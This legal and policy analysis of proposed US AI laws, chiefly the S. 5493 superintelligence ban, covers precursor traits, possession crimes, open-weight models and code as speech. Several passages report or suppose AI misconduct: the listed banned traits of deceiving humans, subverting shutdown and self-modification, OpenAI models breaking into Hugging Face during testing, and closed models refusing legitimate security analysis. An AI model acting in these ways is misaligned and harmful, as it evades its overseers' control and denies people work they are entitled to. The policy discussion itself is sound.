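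Removing the reference to easy modification matters more to open projects. Under the first definition, a developer might have broken the law because a stranger could fine-tune its model past the limit. The newer definition depends on what the system can do, but it does not specify which people the system must exceed or how a court should count domains. Current models write and calculate better than an average adult in many subjects, but leading specialists would be a much higher standard. Whether a system exceeds people in "most" domains could depend on whether the list included cooking, child care and carpentry.

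### Six warning signs

The bill would also ban systems that fall well short of superintelligence. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of them, and would count use solely within an organisation as deployment. Reason quotes the first characteristic as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers.

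Roll Call lists three more: giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The remaining one may be resisting shutdown, since the sponsors' first announcement gave "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of a forbidden ability.

Some of these abilities are much more common than others. Substantial help with a biological weapon is a fairly specific danger that experts can try to measure, but almost any language model will write a deceptive message if asked, and a chatbot that plays a card game may bluff. Congress presumably has in mind a system that misleads the people responsible for it, but the text would have to make that distinction for a judge to apply it. Similarly, "modify its own functions" could describe a system that retrains itself or one that merely edits a settings file.

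S. 5493's pause on advanced AI has a compute threshold, but its ban on precursor characteristics depends on a model's abilities. The ban could therefore cover a small model that a university trained cheaply for virus research. Size thresholds, including those in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, do not cover such models. Closing that gap would require small developers, under threat of prosecution, to find out whether their models showed any of the six traits.

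### The pause and the charter

The bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that "advanced" means trained with at least 10^25 operations, the European threshold for systemic risk, which takes about $14 million of chip time to reach. The 750 H100 chips in the earlier example could do it in a little over a year, so a well-funded university consortium could reach the threshold, but a volunteer group almost certainly could not.

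The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. The Department of Homeland Security opened in January 2003, two months after Congress created it, but it was largely a merger of existing agencies. The new department would have to recruit scarce specialists, and federal agencies often take more than a year to write a major rule. A president could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

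Afterwards, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would submit a plan before development and obtain approval before public deployment. The department could refuse, which makes this a licensing system, unlike the testing duty in S. 2938. Planning ahead would be easier for a company with a fixed product than for a community project, whose contributors may live in several countries and decide what to train as they go. Such a project would first have to form an organisation that could apply.

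Tom's Guide reports that the department could order developers to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. One order to one company might be enough for a closed model, but if the model had been published, the department would have to find everyone who held a copy and order each of them to act.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objects that the country would lose medical and scientific advances, higher productivity and lower costs. In a statement published on the day of the announcement, its president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Development of models below 10^25 operations could continue, as long as they lacked the six traits. But large general-purpose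 models also help researchers, and the pause would stop new ones even if no one had found them dangerous.

Blaze Media's *Bern notice* takes the dangers seriously but objects to giving one cabinet department so much power over a technology. Its concern is that the department would make political decisions about which systems may proceed. Open projects would face that risk too, because the department could delay their approval for reasons that had little to do with safety. Independent advisers and a right of appeal to the courts would reduce this risk, and the bill does provide for an advisory board of experts.

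### Prison, forfeiture and dissolution

According to Tom's Guide, certain company decision-makers and "unaffiliated individuals" who violate the law recklessly could face up to 20 years in prison. A hobbyist who belonged to no company could therefore face the same maximum sentence as a chief executive, while an ordinary engineer at a large laboratory might face no criminal charge because the bill targets the decision-makers there.

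One reason to include unaffiliated people is that a company's executives could otherwise resign and continue the work as private individuals to escape the law. A rule against helping a company evade the ban would address this more precisely, without covering a student who works alone.

A company could also forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. Losing its weights and chips would severely harm a closed laboratory. A non-profit that had already published its weights would lose its computers, but the government would gain nothing by taking ownership of weights that thousands of people have.

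The sponsors also threaten companies with "the corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk. A court or an administration would probably hesitate to dissolve Google over one model, because that would also end its search engine and email service. Dissolving a small non-profit would affect hardly anyone outside its field. Prosecutors might therefore use the penalty mainly against the organisations that contribute least to the danger.

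### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sanders and Casar describe the 20-year maximum as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". This is only partly accurate under federal law. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a person who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon, or who makes or possesses one, faces 25 years to life in prison. Twenty years is the usual maximum for some related crimes.

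| Offence | State of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| Unlawfully possessing nuclear material in circumstances likely to cause death or serious damage | Intentional possession | Up to 20 years, or life in some cases where someone dies |
| Helping a terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme | Wilful participation or knowing support | Up to 20 years |
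| Operating a reactor without a licence | Wilfulness | Up to 10 years, or life if meant to harm the United States |
| Developing or possessing a system forbidden by S. 5493 | Recklessness | Up to 20 years |

S. 5493 is therefore milder than the law on building a bomb, but it requires less proof of the defendant's state of mind and is broader. The Atomic Energy Act defines an atomic weapon by its "principal purpose", so a power reactor is not a weapon even though it relies on the same nuclear reaction. Reactor owners need licences, and the crime is operating without one. Most AI models resemble reactors, since they have many uses and most owners intend no harm. The closest equivalent to a reactor licence in S. 5493 is the charter for advanced AI, but the ban on the six traits applies regardless of purpose.

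Enriched uranium is scarce, takes large facilities to produce and can be detected with instruments, whereas a model file can fit on a portable drive and be copied in minutes. A possession offence for AI models borrowed from nuclear law would therefore catch far more people who mean no harm, although these differences do not show that AI is less dangerous.

### When possession is a crime

Criminal law normally punishes only harmful acts and attempts at them. Under the Model Penal Code, model provisions that many American states have copied, a person attempts a crime by taking a "substantial step" towards it while intending to commit it. Climbing a ladder to a stranger's window may be attempted burglary if the climber intends to burgle the house, but buying the ladder is not.

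Possession offences go further, because the state need not prove that the owner planned any harm. Legislatures use them for machine guns, explosives and dangerous biological agents, which someone could use to do great harm before the police could respond. Such laws are easier to defend when owners can tell which objects the law covers, those objects have few innocent uses, and people who need them can get permission. Owners must also have a way to get rid of a forbidden object without punishment.

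Federal law on biological agents shows how a legislature can meet these conditions. It distinguishes a laboratory that studies anthrax from a group that wants to spread it. Knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that has no reasonable peaceful justification carries up to ten years in prison, and the statute expressly recognises protective purposes and "bona fide research" as justifications. Developing an agent for use as a weapon can bring a life sentence.

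S. 5493 would apply the same threat to both kinds of owner unless its text contains an exception. Neither the sponsors' one-page summary nor their press releases mention one for research or open-source software, although documents that short may omit details. Without an exception, a university that kept a deceptive model to study deception would break the ban, as would safety researchers who train a small model to misbehave to check whether their tests can detect it. Researchers need such models to develop the detection methods an inspector would use.

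### A downloaded model with one listed trait

Suppose a programmer downloads a popular open-weight model to help write software, and researchers later show that the model can automate a large part of AI research. If the programmer has never used it for that, would keeping the file be a crime under S. 5493?

The programmer "possesses" the file in the ordinary sense of the word, because they control the copy and can run it at any time. Someone who used the same model through a website would not possess it. Tom's Guide reports that the ban on superintelligence also covers acquiring and distributing it, so Congress plainly means the ban to apply to people other than the original developer.

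The programmer could argue that weights alone are not a "system", because they do nothing until other software runs them. This defence would be weak if the programmer had that software, which is free and easy to install. A better defence is that the model does not show the trait on the programmer's laptop. Many abilities appear only when a model has enough computing power, web access and software that lets it work on a task for hours. A court would have to decide whether the trait belongs to the weights, which are the same everywhere, or to the whole setup on the laptop.

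The prosecution would also have to prove the programmer's state of mind. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the police found a rifle that someone had altered to fire automatically, and its owner said that it had never done so for him. The Supreme Court required proof that he knew of the features that made it a machine gun, partly because owning a rifle is common and innocent. The same reasoning fits a downloaded model well. But the statute in *Staples* did not specify a state of mind, and Congress can choose a lower standard, as the sponsors have done. The prosecution would have to show only that the programmer knew of a serious risk that the model had the trait and kept the model anyway.

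The programmer would almost certainly be innocent before the researchers published their finding, but might not be after reading about it. Having downloaded the model earlier would probably be no defence. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), a man sued a Georgia sheriff to get back liquor that he had bought legally before the state banned possessing it. The Supreme Court upheld its seizure and destruction, holding that the law was not retroactive because it penalised continuing to possess the liquor after the ban. Congress would need to publish a list of the forbidden models and give people a fixed period in which to delete their copies.

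The ban would also apply to other people in the open-source community. A site that stores the file for download possesses it, and so does a cloud company that runs it for customers. A foundation that gives money to a model project might be "funding" a forbidden system, although it would have a defence if it knew nothing about the model's abilities. Prosecutors might never charge such people if they were careful, but the possibility of a 20-year sentence would lead a university's lawyers to refuse permission long before a judge had settled what the law's terms mean.

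Supporters could say the word "possess" is necessary. American courts might be unable to punish a foreign laboratory that published a superintelligent model, but the government could at least forbid people in the United States to hold or run it. This is the best reason to include possession, and it is much stronger for superintelligence itself than for the six traits.

### Vague words and fair notice

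The Constitution requires a criminal law to be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime and then guess how much risk was too much. The phrase "could lead to" in S. 5493 raises a similar problem. To apply it on its own, a jury would have to predict which of today's abilities might produce a technology that does not yet exist.

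If the six listed traits are the only ones that count, a court could ignore "could lead to" and ask whether the system had one of them. If they are examples, developers would also have to guess which unlisted traits count. Congress can avoid this problem by making the list complete and letting the department add to it by regulation, with advance notice.

Some of the listed traits are vague too. In Reason, Del Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether the doubling that METR estimated counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but argues that "automate" needs no such adverb. That argument may be too quick, because a program that names files and draws graphs automates part of research, and laboratories have used such programs for decades. "Automate the process" more naturally means doing most of the work without people, so software that does half of it would be a hard case for a court.

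The sponsors could reply that criminal laws often contain words such as "reasonable" and "substantial", and that in *Johnson* the Supreme Court accepted laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A laboratory could also evade a precise limit by keeping its model just below the published score. This is a good defence for rules about large companies, which can ask the department for advice before training a model, but it is much weaker for rules about individuals who only download one. Congress could keep the broad words for chartered companies and criminalise possession by anyone else only for models the department had publicly named.

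### Is recklessness enough?

Under the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless only if they ignore a known risk that is substantial and unjustifiable, and doing so departs grossly from what a law-abiding person would do. The standard therefore already excludes accidents and minor risks.

Requiring intent would make the offence nearly useless, because almost nobody at an AI company intends a catastrophe. Requiring knowledge would give executives who suspect that a model could design weapons a reason not to test it, although courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under a recklessness standard, an executive who suspects the danger and refuses to test is more exposed to liability than one who tests carefully and finds nothing.

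The case against the standard is that the sentence is too long for the kind of act it punishes. Under federal law, involuntary manslaughter, which means killing someone through gross carelessness or recklessness, carries at most eight years in prison. S. 5493 would allow 20 years even if nobody came to harm. The bill's supporters can answer that the risk is to millions of people, not one, and that 20 years is only the maximum.

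Punishing reckless possession is harder to justify than punishing reckless development. A developer who spends $14 million training a model can reasonably be expected to find out what it does. People who download files ordinarily have no such duty, and most lack the skill and computers to run dangerous-capability tests. Yet many will have read that AI models can deceive people or help hackers, and a prosecutor could argue that this general awareness shows they knew of a risk. Requiring proof that a downloader knew of the model's specific dangerous trait would protect most of these people, while still allowing courts to punish someone who obtained a banned model after the government had named it.

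### Traits that today's models already have

The sponsors wrote in their September 23 press release that AI models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers", can create new viruses and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Two of these statements closely match listed traits. Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' account, the bill would outlaw AI that frontier laboratories already have.

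A court would look at what a model does in tests, not at how press releases describe the crime. A model that hacks into a poorly protected computer once in a hundred attempts may not have the capacity that Congress had in mind. In the view of Tom's Guide, the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The department would also supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that some systems would be treated less strictly, because this duty would be pointless if every such system had to be eliminated at once.

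But in the same release, Casar said that the bill would "immediately halt" other dangerous abilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of people. Someone who thinks current models are already too dangerous would see banning them as the bill's purpose rather than an objection to it. The sponsors would then have to defend a ban on existing products, a much larger step than the ban on a hypothetical technology that the bill's title suggests.

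A company could retrain its closed model to remove a listed ability, replace the version on its servers and ask the department to check the result. But downloaded copies of an open-weight model would keep the ability, and everyone who held one would still possess a forbidden system. If today's best open models have even one listed trait, the law would make a very large number of people potential offenders on the day it took effect.

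### A narrower ban on AI that builds AI

Casar has since called for a smaller bill on recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. On November 6, a day after METR released its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI". In an interview with the podcast *Machine Gods*, released on November 11, he called a "skinny bill" on the subject "a really important priority" for the next Congress and thought it might win some Republican support. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to S. 5493. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

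A definition would have to separate practices that have no sharp boundaries between them. Programmers at AI companies already use models to write code. A more advanced system might propose experiments, run them overnight and report the results to a person who decides what to do next. In the most automated case, AI would choose the experiments, train its own successor and deploy it without anyone's approval. Outlawing the first practice would stop ordinary software development, but outlawing only the last might come too late, because people could go on signing approvals they no longer understood.

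Lawmakers could also slow the process instead of banning it. Amodei has proposed an agreement with China under which the two countries would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, test models before release, ban some dangerous uses and be able to pause AI development together. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* identifies a tension between that offer and Amodei's wish to hold back Chinese development through chip controls, because China has less reason to make a deal if it expects the restrictions to continue anyway. A speed limit would still allow some automation, but officials would need a reliable measure of progress, and the companies hold most of the data needed to calculate it.

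A narrow ban could spare open projects if it targeted conduct rather than a model's abilities. It would be a crime to run a large automated process that trains a more capable model without obtaining specified human approvals. Possessing a model that could be used in such a process would remain legal, just as owning a computer that could be used for fraud is legal. Congress would also need to set a minimum amount of computation. Otherwise the law would cover a student who asks an open coding model to adjust the training of a tiny image classifier and keeps the better version.

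With those limits, the ban would fall mainly on companies with enough chips to automate serious research, and it would cover the internal use that release rules miss. It would not address the theft of a dangerous model or its escape during a test. It would also be hard to supervise from outside, because an automated training run uses electricity and chips in the same way as one directed by people. Inspectors would need access to the company's internal records and probably to its staff.

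## Leaving publication free and punishing harmful use

Many developers and researchers want the law to let people build and publish models freely and to punish those who use them to do harm. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, sums up this position as "conduct, not code". He was opposing a ban on Chinese open models, but the same argument applies to fines for untested releases and to the crimes in S. 5493.

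### The argument for punishing users

Almost everyone who downloads a general-purpose model uses it lawfully. Suppose 100,000 people download one and ten use it for fraud. A penalty that kept the developer from publishing would deprive the other 99,990 of the model, while the ten could switch to another free one. Criminal law already lets the state punish the ten without deciding which models are dangerous.

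Supporters of this view also ask how much danger an open release adds to what already exists. A 2023 Stanford brief led by Rishi Bommasani called this added danger "marginal risk" and compared open models with closed ones and with web search, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. The brief found limited evidence of added danger and favored capability thresholds and controls at later choke points over blanket restrictions. The comparison should be repeated as models improve. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best Chinese open models trail closed ones by only four to seven months at hacking tasks.

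Rules about code also produce awkward cases. Schnapper-Casteras asks how a ban on Chinese models would treat an American company that runs one on its own servers, a model that an American startup has improved, or a modified version hosted in Europe. A law against break-ins would apply equally to all of these. It would also cover closed models, such as those that OpenAI was testing when they broke into Hugging Face in July. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* argues that the developers who control the models should respond to such incidents with better containment, and that the incidents do not show that every downloadable model should wait for federal review.

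In Truth on the Market, Kristian Stout applies the argument to Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July. The White House accused Moonshot of using deceptive accounts to copy the abilities of Anthropic's Fable, and of using export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Either act would be wrong whether or not Moonshot published its weights. Stout thinks companies that provide access to models can prevent such abuse most cheaply, because they see new accounts, payments and query patterns before any regulator could. His argument is good for models that companies run for customers, but no company sees the queries of someone who runs a downloaded copy.

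### The July 2026 industry letter

On July 24, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share a letter to policymakers from 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. OpenAI and Google signed within a day, and by July 28 the list had 77 names. Amazon signed later. Anthropic is still absent from the much longer list in Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

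The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of them after release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they think prohibition is the wrong response. They argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that outsiders can find weaknesses in a model they can examine, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They ask for more computing power for startups and researchers, and for investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They also want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They think distillation (training one model on another's outputs) should generally remain lawful, with narrow remedies for unlawful copying of closed models.

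The letter leaves open whether developers should have to test a powerful model before publishing it. S. 2938 would require a test without prohibiting open weights, so arguments against prohibition don't directly apply to it. A company that signed the letter could still accept compulsory testing, unless it thought the requirement premature. But the signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If that means waiting until a model has hurt someone, the protection would come too late for an open model.

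Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models. ComplexDiscovery points out that Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Meta and Mistral publish them, and venture capital firms fund startups that cannot afford the best closed models. Schnapper-Casteras is a partner and general counsel at a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

Closed-model companies have the opposite interest, because free models of similar quality threaten their sales. According to an Axios report cited by Lawfare, a source close to the Trump administration said that leading AI laboratories or their allies were lobbying for a ban on open weights. Amodei denies that Anthropic wants one. He proposed three measures in reply to the letter. Tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation would also hinder Anthropic's competitors, but testing all sufficiently capable models would apply to Anthropic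 too.

OpenAI has interests on both sides because it sells closed models and has published an open-weight one, gpt-oss. About a week before the letter appeared, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in better ones. Stout replies that if customers will still pay for the best models, free substitutes pose little threat to that investment.

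### Why researchers want downloadable models

Researchers who have a model's weights can record the numbers inside it while it answers a question, change some of them and see how the answer changes. They can fine-tune the model to measure how easily its refusals disappear, and give the same file to another laboratory to repeat the experiment. The owner of a closed model decides which of these experiments outsiders may run. It can also alter or retire the model, so that nobody outside the company can check earlier results. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), in its comments on possible federal restrictions, included BERT, Pythia and OLMo among the open models whose benefits it wanted to protect.

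Security teams may need open-weight models to respond to an attack. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help analyse the attack. The models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they did not distinguish taking an attack program apart from launching one, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). The staff then used a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which helped them work out how the intrusion had happened. A closed-model company could reduce this problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted version, but they would then depend on the company's approval during an emergency.

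*Position* (2025) proposes requiring leading laboratories to release small "analog" models as stand-ins for their large ones, so that researchers' needs can be met without publishing the most powerful models. It cites research in which safety methods developed on small models also worked on large ones. If that holds generally, researchers can do much of their work on models far below 10^26 operations, which neither S. 2938 nor the FRONTIER Act covers. Researchers' needs are therefore a strong objection to S. 5493, whose ban on listed traits has no minimum size, and a weaker one to testing the few largest models. Some abilities appear only in large models, however, and outsiders cannot study those on a small stand-in.

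### Source code as speech

Opponents of release penalties also argue that the First Amendment protects publication. American courts first decide whether an activity counts as speech and, if it does, how good a reason the government needs to restrict it. A law that targets a message normally faces strict scrutiny. It must be narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest, and it usually fails. A law that targets what something does, and limits expression only as a side effect, faces intermediate scrutiny. It must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden speech much more than that interest requires.

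The argument about software began with Daniel Bernstein, who developed an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student in the 1990s. Export rules required him to get a government licence before publishing it, and the State Department refused. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It gave no opinion on object code, the version that a computer runs. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing and let him publish, so the opinion is influential but not binding.

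The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a professor who wanted to post encryption code online. The court reasoned that programmers communicate through source code just as musicians communicate through scores, which most people cannot read. It considered the code's practical effects only in judging whether the government's restriction was justified. It chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back to the lower court to apply that standard.

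In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit considered a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that even object code could be speech when one programmer communicates with another, but it upheld the ban on distributing the program because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs. Under that reasoning, showing that an AI model file is speech would not prevent the government from restricting the file because of what it does.

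Orin Kerr, a law professor, objected to *Junger* that almost any act communicates something about itself. Robbing a bank can teach someone how to rob a bank, but nobody thinks the First Amendment protects the robbery. By contrast, the Cato Institute's *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Dep't of State* relies on the rule that speech does not lose protection merely because someone else may use it to break the law. That rule helps a publisher only if a court first accepts that the file is speech.

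### The 2026 ruling on gun files

A recent appeal tested these ideas on files that can be used to make guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes designs for guns that people can make with a 3D printer, including a plastic pistol without a serial number. A 2018 New Jersey law makes it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not licensed to manufacture guns. The company challenged the law and lost in the Third Circuit on February 12, 2026 (*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*).

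The court accepted that computer code can be speech but rejected the claim that all code is. To decide, judges must consider the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose and what, if anything, it communicates. Purely functional code, with no expressive purpose or use, gets no First Amendment protection. The company had not given enough detail about its files to pass this test, so the court never decided whether gun designs are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as somewhat encouraging for technology companies because it leaves room to protect code that judges consider expressive.

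The company also argued that the law was too vague, since it covers files that "may be used" to program a printer to make a gun. The court disagreed, because whether a file can do this is a question of fact. Backers of S. 5493 could cite this reasoning to defend the phrase "could lead to". But a jury can hear evidence about whether a printer made a gun from a file, whereas nobody has observed a trait leading to superintelligence.

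In August the company asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) contends that the Third Circuit considered the files' function too early. Courts first treat threats and incitement as speech and then ask when the government may punish them, and the company wants courts to treat code the same way. The petition also warns that the new test is spreading, because a federal court in Florida adopted it two weeks after the ruling. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), lists New Jersey's opposition, filed on November 25, but no decision on whether the Court will take the case.

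### Weights that nobody can read

Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. The best argument against protecting them is in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) by Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor who generally supports open models. He argues that weights mainly instruct a machine. In his example, anyone who knows a little Python can understand the short program that creates a toy model, but even an expert learns nothing from reading the list of numbers that make up its weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that training, not a person, produces the weights. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also conclude that distributing weights is conduct. If courts agree, the slogan "conduct, not code" would no longer protect publishers,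 because publishing weights would itself be conduct that the state may regulate.

Defenders can answer that scientists share many kinds of data that nobody can read without a computer, such as genome sequences. Rozenshtein replies that people mostly use weights to run a model rather than to learn about the world. Under the Third Circuit's test, protection would depend on the release. A laboratory that publishes weights with a paper so that other researchers can examine the model is communicating with experts and has a fair claim to protection, while a company that uploads nearly identical weights so that customers can run a chatbot has a weaker one.

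The public's right to use a model may be a better basis for protection. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not ban the sale of a video game just because nobody reads its object code, and that limits on weights might also violate users' rights if they kept people from using a model. He thinks this rarely matters because most people use models through the cloud. It matters more to people whose lawful requests closed models refuse, as Hugging Face's staff found.

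This argument assumes that using a model involves speech, but courts have not settled whether it does. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) considers it obvious that a model's outputs are protected expression. Salib, writing in the *Washington University Law Review*, compares AI outputs with activities and tools that help people speak, such as loudspeakers, which the law protects less strongly. In a lawsuit by the mother of a teenager who killed himself after using a chatbot, a federal judge was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* notes that the case settled without a definitive answer.

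Judge Rita Lin's ruling for Anthropic against the Pentagon would help an open developer whom officials punished for criticising a testing law, but it doesn't establish a right to publish weights. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". In *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), five groups, including the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), argued that a developer's choices about how its model behaves are protected expression. Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 (Fortune, 2026), but she based her First Amendment ruling on unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. She left open whether choices about a technology's use are themselves speech, according to EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026).

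Even if weights are not speech, the source code, research papers and training methods behind them usually are. A law that restricted only weights would leave a project free to explain how it built its model. Few readers could afford to repeat a training run of 10^26 operations, so the restriction would still have some effect.

### Testing as a prior restraint

A law that requires permission before publication is a prior restraint. Courts distrust such laws more than penalties imposed afterwards, because an official can suppress speech before anyone has heard it and a judge has considered it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision by the censor and prompt review by a court, with the burden of proof on the censor. The Court has been less demanding of permit rules that do not depend on content, such as those for large events in parks,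 but even these need clear standards to limit officials' discretion.

If weights count as speech, S. 2938 would be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it has no deadline for the government and no right of appeal. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit panel objected to similar defects in the export licensing rules. The 2024 Senate bill had 90-day limits and allowed an appeal, but only to the Secretary of Commerce. Anthropic's framework comes closest to what *Freedman* requires with its option that an agency must sue to block a release.

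Some supporters of strict AI laws also take this obstacle seriously. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) write that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet they still classify limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint. Scher works at MIRI, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate the obstacle because it wants tighter limits on AI.

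The Lawfare article, written about an early version of SB 1047, argues that a well-drafted safety law would probably survive a free-speech challenge even if weights have some expressive content. Such a law would restrict models because they help cause mass casualties, regardless of any opinions they express. The article compares it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. A state might lose in court if it rejected every safety certificate unread or set standards that no model could meet.

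This seems the most likely outcome for a narrow rule about biological or cyber dangers, but it is less likely for a broad one. Testing under S. 2938 also covers the erosion of civil liberties and economic competition, and an official who delayed a model because of its political answers would be targeting a message. EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, opposed the June export controls on Anthropic's models on free-speech grounds but accepted that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited, evenhanded rules.

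### What the opponents offer instead

Prosecuting misuse requires little new law, since the June executive order already directs the Attorney General to prioritize AI-enabled computer crime. Courts can also make those who carelessly use or modify models pay damages. Schnapper-Casteras would add action against credential fraud and trade secret theft, limits on prohibited companies' access to advanced chips, and government purchasing rules that favour American models. These measures leave private companies free to run any published weights.

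Action against theft mainly concerns distillation through false accounts. According to Stout, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that a single account might look like an ordinary customer, and only the company can see the pattern across all the accounts.

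It is harder to prove that a particular model was distilled from another. Moonshot denies distilling Fable, and ComplexDiscovery reports that several researchers doubted there had been time to do it on the alleged scale. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and export controls kept customers from using Fable for about half of that time. Any punishment would also come after the weights were public, since Moonshot published them on July 27. Stout adds that putting a company on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, does not stop Americans from downloading its model. The emergency law behind many sanctions exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

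Stronger action against distillation could slow the spread of dangerous abilities and protect companies' revenue, but it would not affect a powerful model that Meta or another developer trained honestly and then published.

The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, proposes protecting laboratories from antitrust lawsuits when they cooperate on security, which leading laboratories want Congress to do. In exchange, a laboratory that claimed the protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, releasing each version only after the model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Just Security reports that companies' lawyers have long discouraged cooperation on security, and that the problem grew when federal agencies withdrew their guidance on collaboration between competitors in late 2024.

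The institute is mainly concerned about dependence on Chinese models. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5%. The institute also cites a 2025 federal test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common tricks to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. Such safeguards matter most to businesses that run a model without modifying it.

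The exchange would give laboratories a reason to accept testing without threatening them with fines. But foreign developers, small groups and any laboratory that did not want antitrust protection could publish without an evaluation. If a failed evaluation excused a laboratory from publishing, one that wanted to keep its models closed would benefit from failing. Evaluators would need to check whether a laboratory had made its model look more dangerous than it was, or had left out a simple change that would have made it safe to release. The institute itself expects the range of suitable models to be narrow, because each must be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish and of little use to anyone trying to copy the laboratory's best work.

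### When punishing the user is not enough

Punishment deters a criminal only if there is a fair chance of conviction. A fraudster who faces five years in prison and a 10% chance of conviction has an expected sentence of six months. If the chance falls to 1%, the expected sentence falls to 18 days, and a legislature would have to raise the prison term to 50 years to bring it back to six months. Open weights can lower the chance of conviction because their users are the hardest to identify, yet the "conduct, not code" approach depends most on catching users of these models.

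Police can still follow other evidence, since fraudsters need bank accounts and intruders leave traces on the computers they enter. Such evidence is less useful when the suspect lives in a country that will not extradite them, or works for its government. The threat of prison also does little to deter a person who is willing to die in an attack.

Some harmful events also have no criminal user. The main federal hacking law punishes people who access a computer intentionally. OpenAI's staff apparently did not intend their models to break into Hugging Face, so they probably did not commit a crime under that law. A hobbyist who gives a downloaded model a harmless task and web access could also cause a break-in without intending one. Punishing deliberate misuse would not cover these cases, though civil liability might cover the damage.

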